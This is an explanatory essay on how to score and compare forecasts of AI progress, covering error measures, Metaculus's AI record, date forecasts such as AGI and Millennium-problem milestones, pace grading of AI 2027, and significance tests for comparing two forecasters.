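Dividing each miss by the typical past change cancels the units. If a benchmark's best score has typically moved 10 points per period, A's miss of 4 points becomes 0.4 and B's miss of 9 becomes 0.9. If the company's revenue has typically moved $12 billion per period, A's revenue miss becomes 0.75 and B's becomes 0.5. A's average is then 0.58 and B's is 0.70, whether the scorer records revenue in millions or billions. A value of 2 means that a forecaster's errors were about twice as large as the naive forecaster's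 past errors.

Armstrong and Collopy had earlier suggested dividing by the naive forecaster's error on the same question. If the forecast is 120, the last value was 105 and the outcome is 115, the relative error is 5/10, or 0.5. If the quantity doesn't change, the naive error is zero and the ratio is infinite, which could easily happen with a benchmark whose top score hasn't changed. Armstrong and Collopy replaced ratios above 10 with 10 and ratios below 0.01 with 0.01. Hyndman and Koehler's version avoids most of this problem because its denominator is an average over many past changes. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds that their measure fits the standard tests of equal accuracy that began with Diebold and Mariano, while various other measures do not.

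Dividing errors by the average past change can cause other problems with AI data. Many benchmarks are so new that they have only two or three past values. And where a quantity grows exponentially, past changes are much smaller than future ones. If the length of task that AI can complete goes from 15 minutes to 30 and then 60, the average change is 22.5 minutes. When it next doubles to 120 minutes, a forecast of no change is off by 60 minutes and has a scaled error of 2.7, even though the growth rate stayed the same.

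**Logarithms.** For quantities that grow by multiplication, such as revenue and task length, it makes more sense to score the ratio of forecast to outcome:

Log error = |ln(x) − ln(y)| = |ln(x/y)|

With base-2 logarithms, the error is measured in doublings. If the true task length is 4 hours, forecasts of 2 hours and 8 hours are both one doubling off, although their raw errors are 2 hours and 4 hours. In the series from 15 to 120 minutes, every step is one doubling, so a no-change forecast has the same error each time. Financial researchers routinely take logarithms of prices, according to Stephen Taylor's commentary in the exchange accompanying Armstrong and Collopy's *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992).

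Three surveys that Gneiting summarises found percentage errors to be the most common measure in business, but they penalise high forecasts more than low ones. Someone who forecasts half the true revenue is 50% off, while someone who forecasts double is 100% off. A forecast that is too low can never be more than 100% off, but one that is too high can be off by any amount. Using percentage errors to score AI revenue forecasts would therefore give cautious forecasters an advantage over bold ones before any results came in.

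Taking logarithms doesn't change which outcome is the median, so absolute log error still suits a forecaster who was asked for a median. It does change which forecast minimizes expected squared error. The forecaster who expected either 2 hours or 12 should report the mean of 6 hours under ordinary squared error but 4.1 hours under squared log error.

**Log-odds.** Benchmark scores can't grow by multiplication for long, because they stop at 100%. A common remedy is to convert a score s, in percent, to

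Log-odds = ln[s / (100 − s)]

and measure errors on that scale. A rise from 50% to 60% is then worth 0.41 and a rise from 85% to 95% is worth 1.21. Both are 10 points, but the first reduces the AI's failures by a fifth and the second by two thirds. The conversion can change the ranking of forecasters too, since the size of A's 30-point miss now depends on where it happened. If A forecast 40% and the result was 70%, the error is 1.25. If A forecast 65% and the result was 95%, it is 2.33.

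Log-odds are least reliable at the ends of the scale. On a test with 500 problems, such as SWE-bench Verified, going from 98% to 99% means solving five more problems, yet in log-odds it counts for more than going from 50% to 60%, which means solving 50 more. If a few problems near the top have faulty answers, they can dominate the measured error. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so a scorer has to cut the scale off somewhere. It seems sensible to use log-odds for the middle of the range and to report percentage points alongside them.

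### Whether one large miss should decide

Besides its dependence on units, Armstrong and Collopy found that RMSE ranks forecasting methods inconsistently. They divided 90 annual series from the M-competition into five groups of 18 and ranked 11 methods within each group. They did much the same with 101 quarterly series. A reliable measure should rank the methods similarly in each group. The average correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.20 for RMSE, and slightly negative for eight-quarter-ahead forecasts. The most reliable measure, at 0.70, was also the crudest, the percentage of series on which a method beat the naive forecast. RMSE would have needed 170 annual series to match the statistical significance that this measure reached with 18.

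The result is alarming for anyone with only eight questions, but some of the unreliability must come from the scale problem, which A and B don't have. Armstrong and Collopy studied automatic methods applied to economic and demographic series of very different sizes. Armstrong and Collopy also warn that human judgement may call for other measures. Their argument about extreme errors still applies here, because B's lead on RMSE depends on one benchmark that a different set of eight might easily not have included.

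Measures that are less sensitive to extreme errors all favour A. The median absolute error is 5.5 points for A and 9.5 for B. The geometric mean of the ratios of A's error to B's on each benchmark is about two thirds. A was also closer on seven benchmarks and B on only one, though this count gives the same weight to benchmark 8, where A missed by 30 points, as to benchmark 6, where B's error was only one point larger than A's.

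Defenders of RMSE object to this. Armstrong and Collopy concede that large errors are sometimes the main concern, as with droughts, floods and power shortages, and that RMSE may then be appropriate if scale is not a problem. They also rate it the best of their six measures for its relationship to decisions. Taylor says that finance researchers would hesitate to drop outliers because "they are a real phenomenon having important practical consequences". Outliers could have important consequences in AI too. A government that relied on A would have been well informed about seven benchmarks and seriously misled about the eighth. If the eighth measured the ability to carry out cyberattacks, the government might reasonably have preferred B's forecasts.

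Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, in the same exchange, conclude that the search for a single best measure "is doomed to failure" and recommend looking at several. Armstrong and Collopy answer that people who have many measures tend to pick the ones that support what they already believe, and report that this happened in the arguments over the M-competition. Both points are persuasive, and a scorer can address both by naming one main measure before the results arrive and publishing the individual errors so that readers can try other measures. Readers would then see that the comparison between A and B depends entirely on benchmark 8.

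### The dispute over Metaculus's AI record

In 2023 Metaculus replied to a claim that its performance on yes-or-no questions about AI was "near chance" with an analysis of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and 88 about quantities or dates. The site's Community Prediction is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Its Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records and moves the combined probability away from 50%, because combined forecasts tend to be too close to 50%.

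| | Brier score (yes-or-no questions) | CRPS (quantities and dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus said that the Brier score of 0.237 that critics cited for the Community Prediction came from a small subset of its AI questions. Over all 64 questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.207, 17% below the baseline, and the Metaculus Prediction scored 27% below it. Metaculus also pointed out that picking probabilities at random would give an average score of 0.33.

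Metaculus then asked how low the score could have been. If an event has probability p, even a forecaster who knows p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is above 0.207 whenever p is between about 29% and 71%. Metaculus simulated its 64 questions, assuming that the average Community Prediction on each was exactly right, and the simulated score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So the record is compatible with perfect calibration on hard questions. That doesn't answer the charge, however, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be no better than chance, for example by saying 50% on a long series of coin flips.

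A fairer test is whether the forecasts beat a simple rule. In *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, Grilo (2023) predicted each question from the share of earlier questions in its categories that had resolved yes. On AI questions this rule scored 0.248, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. By Grilo's count, the Community Prediction scored 0.210 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.160. He explains that someone would get a Brier score of 0.210 by saying 54% for every event that happened and 46% for every event that didn't, so the Community Prediction was better than chance but not by much. The Metaculus Prediction, equivalent to saying 60% and 40%, was clearly better.

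Grilo found a much lower Brier score, 0.127, for the Community Prediction on all the site's questions. Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, so the difference doesn't show that the community is worse at AI than at other subjects. A forecaster who knows that a coin and a die are both fair expects a score of 0.25 on whether the coin will land heads, but 0.14 on whether the die will show a six. The AI questions may have been closer to coin tosses, as Metaculus suspected.

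A forecaster's score also depends on when the forecasts are scored. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported an overall Brier score of 0.126 for Metaculus, averaged over each question's lifetime. A reader of the analysis got 0.092 by using the forecasts as they stood at resolution.

On questions about quantities and dates, both predictions had a CRPS at least 40% below the baseline's. When Metaculus resampled its questions to see how much luck could matter, a score as bad as the baseline's occurred less than 0.1% of the time. But the baseline was easy to beat because it spread probability evenly over the range the question's writer had allowed, so anyone who knew roughly where the quantity stood had an advantage. A no-change forecast or an extrapolated trend would have been harder to beat.

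The Metaculus Prediction did better on yes-or-no questions, but the Community Prediction did slightly better on quantities and dates. Unlike the reversal between A and B, this one involves different questions as well as different measures, so the CRPS may not be responsible for it. A Metaculus researcher added that the Community Prediction's advantage on quantities and dates was larger under the log score. The community had been overconfident on its worst questions, and the Metaculus Prediction exaggerated that overconfidence. This hurt it more under the log score, which has no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, than under the CRPS, which can't be worse than 1 on Metaculus's scale.

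Metaculus was evaluating its own forecasts. A reader mentioned this conflict of interest and asked for the data and code, and the researcher pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code. The figures may well be right, and Grilo's figures for the Community Prediction are close to them. "Near chance" was an unfair description of the Metaculus Prediction and of the forecasts of quantities and dates. For the Community Prediction on yes-or-no questions, it was exaggerated but partly true.

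### The Metaculus AI tournament

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus in 2019 for a tournament with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed, using a log score that compares the forecast with an even spread over the question's range. A score of zero means the forecast did no better than the even spread. With base-2 logarithms, each additional point means the forecast gave the outcome twice as much probability density.

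The tournament forecasts scored 0.701 on average, so they typically gave the outcome about 1.6 times the density that an even spread would have given it. The average for all such questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times the density of an even spread. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" on these questions.

Peter Mühlbacher, who had worked on the site's own analysis, raised two objections. First, he pointed out that a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice, which gives 7 the highest probability and 2 and 12 the lowest, beats an even spread across the possible totals only two times in three. A figure of 70% therefore needn't mean that a forecaster is weak. Prieto accepted the example and concluded that forecasts should be compared with the best simple alternative available, which he had taken to be the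 even spread. Second, Mühlbacher noted that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus. Comparing them with the rest of the site at closing time therefore seemed unfair. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat.

Prieto's more useful finding was that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. For each question, he looked at where the outcome fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should fall in the upper half about as often as in the lower half. They did so over all the questions combined, which concealed the opposite errors in different categories. Prieto doubted that every category showed a lasting bias. The largest misses on computing came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which he attributed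 to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Most of the forecasts also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

A single average would have hidden the pattern, and newer scorings also report results by category. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the combined forecast in the 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. One participant registered predictions in December 2024 and scored them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Those predictions were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. A scorer would have to put percentage points and dollars on a common scale to say how much worse the revenue forecast was.

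## Scoring predicted dates, including events that have not happened

A and B's eight benchmark forecasts all came due at the same time, but date forecasts rarely do. An event may happen before or after its predicted date, or it may not have happened yet. Scorers need a way to measure how far off a predicted date was and a rule for when the event has not occurred.

### Years and ratios

The simplest error measure is the number of years between the predicted date and the actual one. Suppose A predicted in 2016 that AI would pass some test in 2030, B made the same prediction in 2025, and AI passed it in 2026. Both were four years off, even though B had nine more years of news to draw on. A expected a wait of 14 years that turned out to be 10, while B expected a wait of five years that turned out to be one.

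Dividing the predicted wait by the actual wait brings out the difference:

Ratio = (predicted date − date of forecast) / (actual date − date of forecast)

A perfect forecast has a ratio of 1. A's ratio is 1.4 and B's is 5. Scorers can take the logarithm of the ratio, as with revenue and task length.

Errors in years also depend on how far ahead the predicted date was. The event can't happen before the forecast is made, so a date one year ahead can be at most a year too late, while a date 30 years ahead can be up to 30 years too late. If a scorer averages errors in years over many questions, the long-range ones will usually affect the average most.

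The two measures can rank two forecasters differently even when both answer the same question on the same day. If A predicts 5 years, B predicts 16 and the event takes 10, A has the smaller error in years (5 against 6), but B has the smaller error by ratio (a factor of 1.6 against 2).

Ratios exaggerate misses over short waits. A forecaster who predicts an event in a month and sees it after a week has roughly the same ratio as one who predicts 40 years and sees it after 10. Only the second miss matters to a government that needs five years to prepare. The ratio is fairer for comparing forecasters who started at different times, but the error in years is more useful to people making plans.

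### Which events to count

Suppose A and B each predict when AI will reach ten milestones. A predicts 4 years for every milestone and B predicts 11. The milestones arrive every two years, from year 2 to year 20.

At the end of year 6, three milestones have arrived. On those three, A's average error is 1.3 years and B's is 7, so A looks far better. By year 20 all ten have arrived, and A's average error is 7.4 years while B's is 5. A was ahead at first because A had predicted early dates for everything, and only the early milestones had arrived by year 6.

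A scorer who instead counts only forecasts whose dates have passed makes the opposite mistake. At the end of year 6, all of A's dates have passed, and eight of the ten milestones did not happen by the dates A predicted. None of B's dates has passed, so B has no failures. Lists of failed AI predictions have this problem, since a forecast for 2060 can't appear on one yet.

Statisticians call an event that hasn't happened by the end of the observation period *censored*. Its date is unknown but must be later than the present. At the end of year 6, A's error on each of the seven milestones that haven't happened is already at least two years, while B's could still be zero. If the forecasters gave probabilities, a better method is to choose a cut-off date and, for each milestone, score the probability each forecaster gave to its arrival by then.

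### What six years without AGI are worth

The same method works for AGI. Suppose that at the end of 2020 A gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 5 years and B gave it a 50% chance within 30, each with a constant yearly chance. If A's yearly chance is h, then (1 − h)⁵ = 0.5, which makes h about 12.9%. B's yearly chance is about 2.3%. The probability of no AGI by the end of 2026, six years later, was

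A: 0.5^(6/5) = 0.44

B: 0.5^(6/30) = 0.87

B gave twice as much probability as A to what happened, so six years of waiting favour B by only two to one. A reader who trusted A and B equally in 2020 should now give B's forecast a weight of two thirds and A's one third. The passing of A's median date is weak evidence against A's forecast, though many people would call the forecast a failure.

With these two forecasts the ratio doubles every six years, so it would take about 26 years to reach twenty to one. The arrival of AGI would be more informative. If AGI came during 2027, the whole record would favour A by 2.8 to one, and it would still favour A for any arrival up to about 2035.

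Scorers can easily make the evidence look stronger than it is. One mistake is to read the ratio of two Brier scores as the strength of the evidence. For AGI arriving by the end of 2026, A's score is 0.32 and B's is 0.02, which is about 19 times better, but the evidence favours B by only two to one. Another mistake is to treat forecasts of arrival by the end of 2021, by the end of 2022 and so on as six separate results. Multiplying the six probabilities would favour B by eleven to one, because it counts the early years without AGI repeatedly. The correct method is to take, for each year, the probability that AGI would not arrive in that year given that it hadn't arrived before. Multiplying those six probabilities gives two to one again.

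The assumption of a constant yearly chance matters less. If A had thought AGI would come either within five years or not for decades, A's probability of no arrival would be about 0.5 and the ratio would be about 1.7.

A larger assumption is that no system has yet met the definition of AGI being used. The researchers in the Cybernews poll who said that AGI already exists would reject this assumption. According to Playtech, the poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. If a system first met that definition during 2026, the record favours A by 3.2 to one. HLMI is a more demanding standard, and far fewer people would say that a system has met it. A and B must have meant the same thing by AGI, and the scorer has to use their definition.

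The absence of HLMI so far is only weak evidence about the accuracy of the large surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported an overall forecast from late 2023 that gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. That forecast therefore gave at least a 90% chance that HLMI would not arrive by the end of 2026. Waiting also won't soon show which version of the questionnaire produced the better forecast. The version that asked for years at fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years ahead, while the version that asked for probabilities at fixed years put it 34 years ahead. If each forecast implies a constant yearly chance of arrival, three years without HLMI favour the 34-year forecast by only about 1.06 to one.

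### The 2016 survey, scored in 2023

The 2016 survey of AI researchers also asked about 32 narrower tasks. In the AI Impacts blog post *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had achieved 10 of them by 2023, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The experts had expected about nine. He scored all 32 tasks at one cut-off, so his result doesn't have the selection problem that A and B's milestones had.

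The survey called a task "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of deciding to. To allow for that year, Levermore used the experts' probabilities for 5.5 years after the survey and checked whether AI had publicly done the task by February 2023, 6.5 years after it. Labs may have had abilities they hadn't disclosed, which would make his count too low.

The experts had given the years by which each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and none of these years was exactly 5.5 for most tasks. Levermore rounded down to the nearest probability given. If the median expert gave Python programming a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, he counted the forecast as 10%. He also counted the four tasks below 10% as 10%. This left very few distinct forecasts:

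| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score was 0.21, compared with the usual baseline of 0.25. The newsletter copy of the post still shows Levermore's first result, 0.19, which he corrected after changing his verdict on two tasks. He decided that AI hadn't beaten the best human players of the video game StarCraft, but that it could explain its own play in games. Only the second change affected the score. The StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens, while the forecast about explaining play was 10%, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81.

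Counting GPT-4 would also have changed the Brier score, raising it to 0.24. In the comments on the forum copy, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, Levermore said he thought the model could write a high-school essay that would get high marks. His criteria excluded GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but he thought it would be reasonable to count it because its abilities were fully developed by February.

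Levermore thought that rounding down was unfair to the experts, but it seems to have made little difference overall. Drawing straight lines between the dates in his table instead gives a Brier score of 0.22. Some individual forecasts do change a lot. For example, the chance that AI would beat the best humans at Angry Birds rises from 50% to 80%, and he judged that this hadn't happened. The usual alternative to rounding is to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement.

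Levermore also tested whether the experts were too optimistic or too cautious by lengthening or shortening every predicted wait. Waits 1.2 times longer gave a Brier score of 0.25, and waits 1.2 times shorter gave 0.24. At a factor of 1.5, the longer waits scored 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both) and the shorter ones 0.29. He concluded that the experts had been about right on average. The test is good because it uses ratios, but the differences between the scores are small, given that changing the verdict on one 10% forecast moves the score by 0.025.

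The experts' score mostly reflects how closely they predicted the total number of tasks achieved. Someone who expected nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved and gave each a 28% chance would have scored 0.22. There is also some evidence that the experts knew which tasks would come first, because randomly shuffling their forecasts among the tasks worsens the score to about 0.27, averaged over all possible shuffles. Levermore got 0.31 from a single shuffle, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. About 70% of the total error comes from six tasks to which the experts had given low probabilities. Five of the six involved producing text, code or transcripts, or answering questions.

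Levermore left out the respondents who had been asked for the probability of each task within 10, 20 and 50 years, because none of those dates had come. The ten-year date came in 2026 and needs no rounding. These respondents may score differently from those asked for a year. For producing a song that reaches the top forty, the median respondent asked for a year gave a 50% chance within ten years, and the median respondent asked for a probability gave 27.5%. If AI had done it by 2026, the squared errors would be 0.25 and 0.53.

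### A maths forecast with a disputed outcome

In the December 2024 round, the median date for AI solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. This was later than in the previous round, which had put it 27 years ahead, or about 2050, whereas the date for HLMI moved earlier. The two dates are also hard to reconcile, since machines that did every task better than people would presumably be better at unsolved mathematics too. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented among the 1,580 respondents.

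On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accepted the claim in its headline and noted that the result was controversial.

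Two weeks later, mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). The main dispute was over which problem OpenAI had solved. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, hadn't accepted the proof in September, and OpenAI said it wouldn't claim the money, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

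Newer results have made this dispute less important for the forecast. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes equations, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

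The Riemann proof has better evidence than the new Navier–Stokes result. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, so someone still has to check that the statement is the real problem. On 21 November, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody outside the team had checked the Navier–Stokes result when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared later that month.

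As of early December, the Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award a prize for the Riemann proof. Its president told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", as The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports.

Neither proof perfectly matches a forecast that AI will solve a Millennium problem. OpenAI's system produced its own proof, but possibly of a convenient version of the problem. The Riemann proof addresses the right problem, but a mathematician chose the approach and worked with the AI. A strict scorer could wait for the institute to rule. But the survey question named the Millennium problems only as examples and didn't mention a prize, so it seems reasonable to count the event as having happened in autumn 2026.

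The survey's error is large whichever date the scorer picks. In December 2024, the median respondent predicted a wait of 29 years. If the scorer uses September 2026 as the date, the actual wait was 21 months, so the forecast was 27 years too late and the predicted wait was about 17 times the actual one. If the scorer instead waited for a prize and the institute awarded one at the end of 2028, the error would still be 25 years, though the ratio would fall to about 7. Counting from the survey's publication, in the month of OpenAI's announcement, would make the actual wait close to zero and the ratio extremely large.

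The dispute could matter much more for questions with a deadline. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. His Brier score on that question will be 0.86 if it resolves yes and 0.005 if the official answer comes too late. The deadline for experts surveyed in 2025 was 2040, which gives the institute plenty of time to decide. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of these experts gave a probability of 81% and another quarter only 30%. Those forecasts would score 0.04 and 0.49 if the question resolves yes.

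### Grading a date before it comes

Some forecasts describe the steps towards an event as well as its date, so scorers can check progress before the event happens. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means reality is moving as fast as the scenario, 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 half as fast.

For an event that has happened, the pace is again the predicted wait divided by the actual wait. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that a company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October. The predicted wait was two months and the actual wait was six, so the pace was about a third. The four-month error would look trivial in a table of errors in years.

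When AI hasn't reached the predicted level, the scorer can measure how much of the predicted progress it has made. The scenario predicted that the SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85%. The actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 of the 13 predicted points, or about a fifth of the predicted progress, assuming linear progress. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

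The multiplier also depends on which version of a forecast the scorer uses. The group had published a graph of METR's 80% time horizon that contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the line on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the group's own model. The graders report both figures. Scorers should normally use the forecast as published, which here gives 0.66.

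The February 2026 grading then had to combine the separate multipliers. Its headline figure of 65% was based on aggregates by category, which ranged from 58% to 66%. Over individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. These figures were higher because many of the predictions concerned computing power, and those were mostly on pace. The type of mean also affects the result. Paces of 2 and 0.5 have an arithmetic mean of 1.25 but a geometric mean of 1.

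These choices have large effects on predicted dates. The scenario put its "takeoff", the progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence, between the start and end of 2027, which was 1.75 to 2.75 years after publication. Dividing those times by the group's 65% pace gives 2.7 to 4.2 years, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The takeoff would run from spring 2027 to mid-2028 at the median pace of 84%, and from spring 2028 to the end of 2029 at 58%. Changing only how the graders average the same predictions therefore moves the end of the takeoff by a year and a half.

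The group doubted that the pace would stay constant. It expected growth in computing power and the number of researchers to slow, and after allowing for this, its model gave a takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Later estimates of the pace were higher. In July 2026 the group added a note that newer data suggested about 75%, and in October Todd cited a later update that put it at 70–90%. The scenario was faster than its writers' median forecast, so they should have expected a pace somewhat below 100%.

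Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which put its central AGI date in the 2050s, can also be checked before that date. She predicted the growth of *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. According to Astral Codex Ten, she was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Newer estimates put the annual gain at about 200%, or a factor of 3.

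If effective compute multiplies by g each year, reaching G times today's level takes ln(G)/ln(g) years. In the newer estimates, computing power itself grows 3.6-fold a year. Raising the yearly gain from algorithms from 1.3-fold to 3-fold therefore raises g from about 4.7 to 10.8, which shortens the wait for any given G by about a third. A scorer can then say that Cotra's forecast was too late if AGI needs as much effective compute as she thought, but nobody can check that requirement until AGI arrives.

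## Testing whether one forecaster beat another

On the eight benchmarks, A has the lower MAE and B has the lower RMSE, but either lead could be luck. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, imagines the same problem in economics, where a survey forecast of inflation has a mean squared error of 1.80 and a forecast taken from bond prices has an error of 1.92. The survey forecast may be "truly superior or merely lucky".

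Several statistical tests for telling skill from luck give p-values from 0.07 to 1.00 on A and B's record. Nearly all of that spread comes from A's 30-point miss on benchmark 8.

### Pairing the errors by question

Each test starts from the loss difference on every question (A's error minus B's, so a negative value favours A).

| Benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
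| Difference in absolute error | −5 | −5 | −2 | −6 | −4 | −1 | −6 | +17 |
| Difference in squared error | −65 | −75 | −28 | −72 | −80 | −11 | −120 | +731 |

The average difference is −1.5 for absolute errors, in A's favour, and +35 for squared errors, in B's favour.

Some questions are much harder than others, and subtracting one forecaster's error from the other's on each question removes the variation this causes. Suppose A misses three questions by 2, 10 and 30 points and B misses them by 3, 12 and 33. A was closer every time, by 1, 2 and 3 points. Without the pairing, the gap of 2 between their average errors of 14 and 16 would look meaningless, because both forecasters' errors vary by tens of points, mostly because of the questions.

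Döhrn (2019), in *Comparing Forecast Accuracy in Small Samples*, compares forecasting to a medical treatment. Two forecasters have the same data but "treat" it differently, and the test shows whose treatment works better. The comparison is fair only if both had the same data, so a scorer should use only the questions that both answered at about the same time, even if that means discarding part of each record.

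Pairing can also remove errors that both forecasters share. Diebold points out that forecasters use overlapping information, so a drift in both sets of errors may cancel when you subtract one set from the other. If A and B both underestimate AI progress by a little more each year, their errors will grow, but the difference between them may stay steady.

### The paired t-test

The paired t-test compares the average difference with its standard error:

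t = d̄ / (s/√n)

Here d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. For A and B's absolute errors, d̄ is −1.5 and s is 7.69, so the standard error is 2.72, t is −0.55 and the p-value is 0.60.

The t-test's null hypothesis is that the long-run average difference is zero. The test assumes that the differences are independent and come from one normal distribution. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, note that under these conditions no other test of a zero average is more powerful. In large samples the t-test works approximately even without normality. But there are only eight questions here, and A and B's differences don't look normal, since seven lie between −6 and −1 and the eighth is +17.

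The difference on benchmark 8 moves the average from −4.1 to −1.5 and raises the standard deviation from 2.0 to 7.7. Both changes bring t closer to zero. Without that benchmark, t would be −5.6 and the p-value about 0.001.

One enormous error can stop A from being significantly better than B, but the larger standard deviation also prevents that error from making B significantly better than A. If the scale had no upper limit, A could have missed the eighth question by any amount. A bigger miss would raise the average difference, but it would raise the standard deviation almost in proportion, so t would stay below 1 and the p-value above 0.35 however bad the miss.

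### Counting wins and ranking them

The *sign test* counts how often each forecaster was closer and ignores the size of the differences. If each forecaster is equally likely to be closer on any question, A's number of wins behaves like the number of heads in eight coin tosses. The probability of seven or more heads is 9/256. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in B's favour gives 18/256, or about 0.07.

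The sign test requires the questions to be independent, but the differences in error need not be normally distributed or even have the same distribution on every question. This suits AI surveys, where one question may be far more uncertain than the next. But the test's null hypothesis is that the median difference is zero, and Diebold and Lopez warn that this differs from the usual hypothesis about averages. If A is 2 points closer than B on nine questions out of ten and 18 points further away on the tenth, their average errors are equal, but a sign test with enough questions would correctly find that A is usually closer.

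The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* takes some account of the size of the differences. It ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks of the questions each forecaster won. For A and B, the difference of 1 point gets rank 1, the 2 gets rank 2 and the 4 gets rank 3. The two 5s share ranks 4 and 5, so each counts as 4.5, and likewise each 6 counts as 6.5. The 17 gets rank 8. It comes from benchmark 8, the only one B won, so B's total is 8 and A's is 28.

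If the two forecasters are equally accurate, each rank is equally likely to go to either. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the eight ranks, and 23 of them give B a total of 8 or less. Doubling gives a p-value of 46/256, or 0.18. A's large miss counts for more than in the sign test, but still not for much, because a difference of 7 points would have received the same rank as the difference of 17.

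The Wilcoxon test assumes that the differences are symmetric about zero when the null hypothesis is true, so that a 17-point loss for A is as likely as a 17-point win. According to Diebold and Lopez, the test can be more powerful than the sign test when the symmetry holds. Eight differences are too few to check the symmetry, and A's pattern of small wins and one large loss gives some reason to doubt it.

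### Flipping the signs

A permutation test uses the full size of every difference. If A and B are equally accurate, swapping their errors on any question shouldn't matter. Each swap reverses the sign of that question's difference. The scorer calculates the average difference for each of the 256 combinations of signs, then counts how many of these averages are at least as far from zero as the observed average.

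For absolute errors, 178 of the 256 combinations qualify, so the p-value is 0.70. For squared errors, all 256 qualify, so the p-value is 1.00. This is because the difference of 731 on benchmark 8 is larger than the other seven differences combined, which come to 451. Whatever signs the differences take, their total must be at least 731 − 451 = 280 away from zero, and B's actual lead on squared error is exactly 280. The test therefore detects no evidence in the squared errors that one forecaster is better than the other, but this doesn't prove that A and B are equally good.

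Swapping the names assumes more than equal average accuracy. *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (2017) points out that the method tacitly requires the differences to follow the same distribution after any change of signs. Take again the case in which A wins nine questions in ten by 2 points and loses the tenth by 18, so that the two forecasters have the same average error. There is a 43% chance that a set of eight questions will contain none of the bad ones. A would then win all eight, and the sign-flip test would give a p-value of 0.008. The other tests would also give misleading results, because no calculation on those eight questions can detect a rare large loss that isn't among them.

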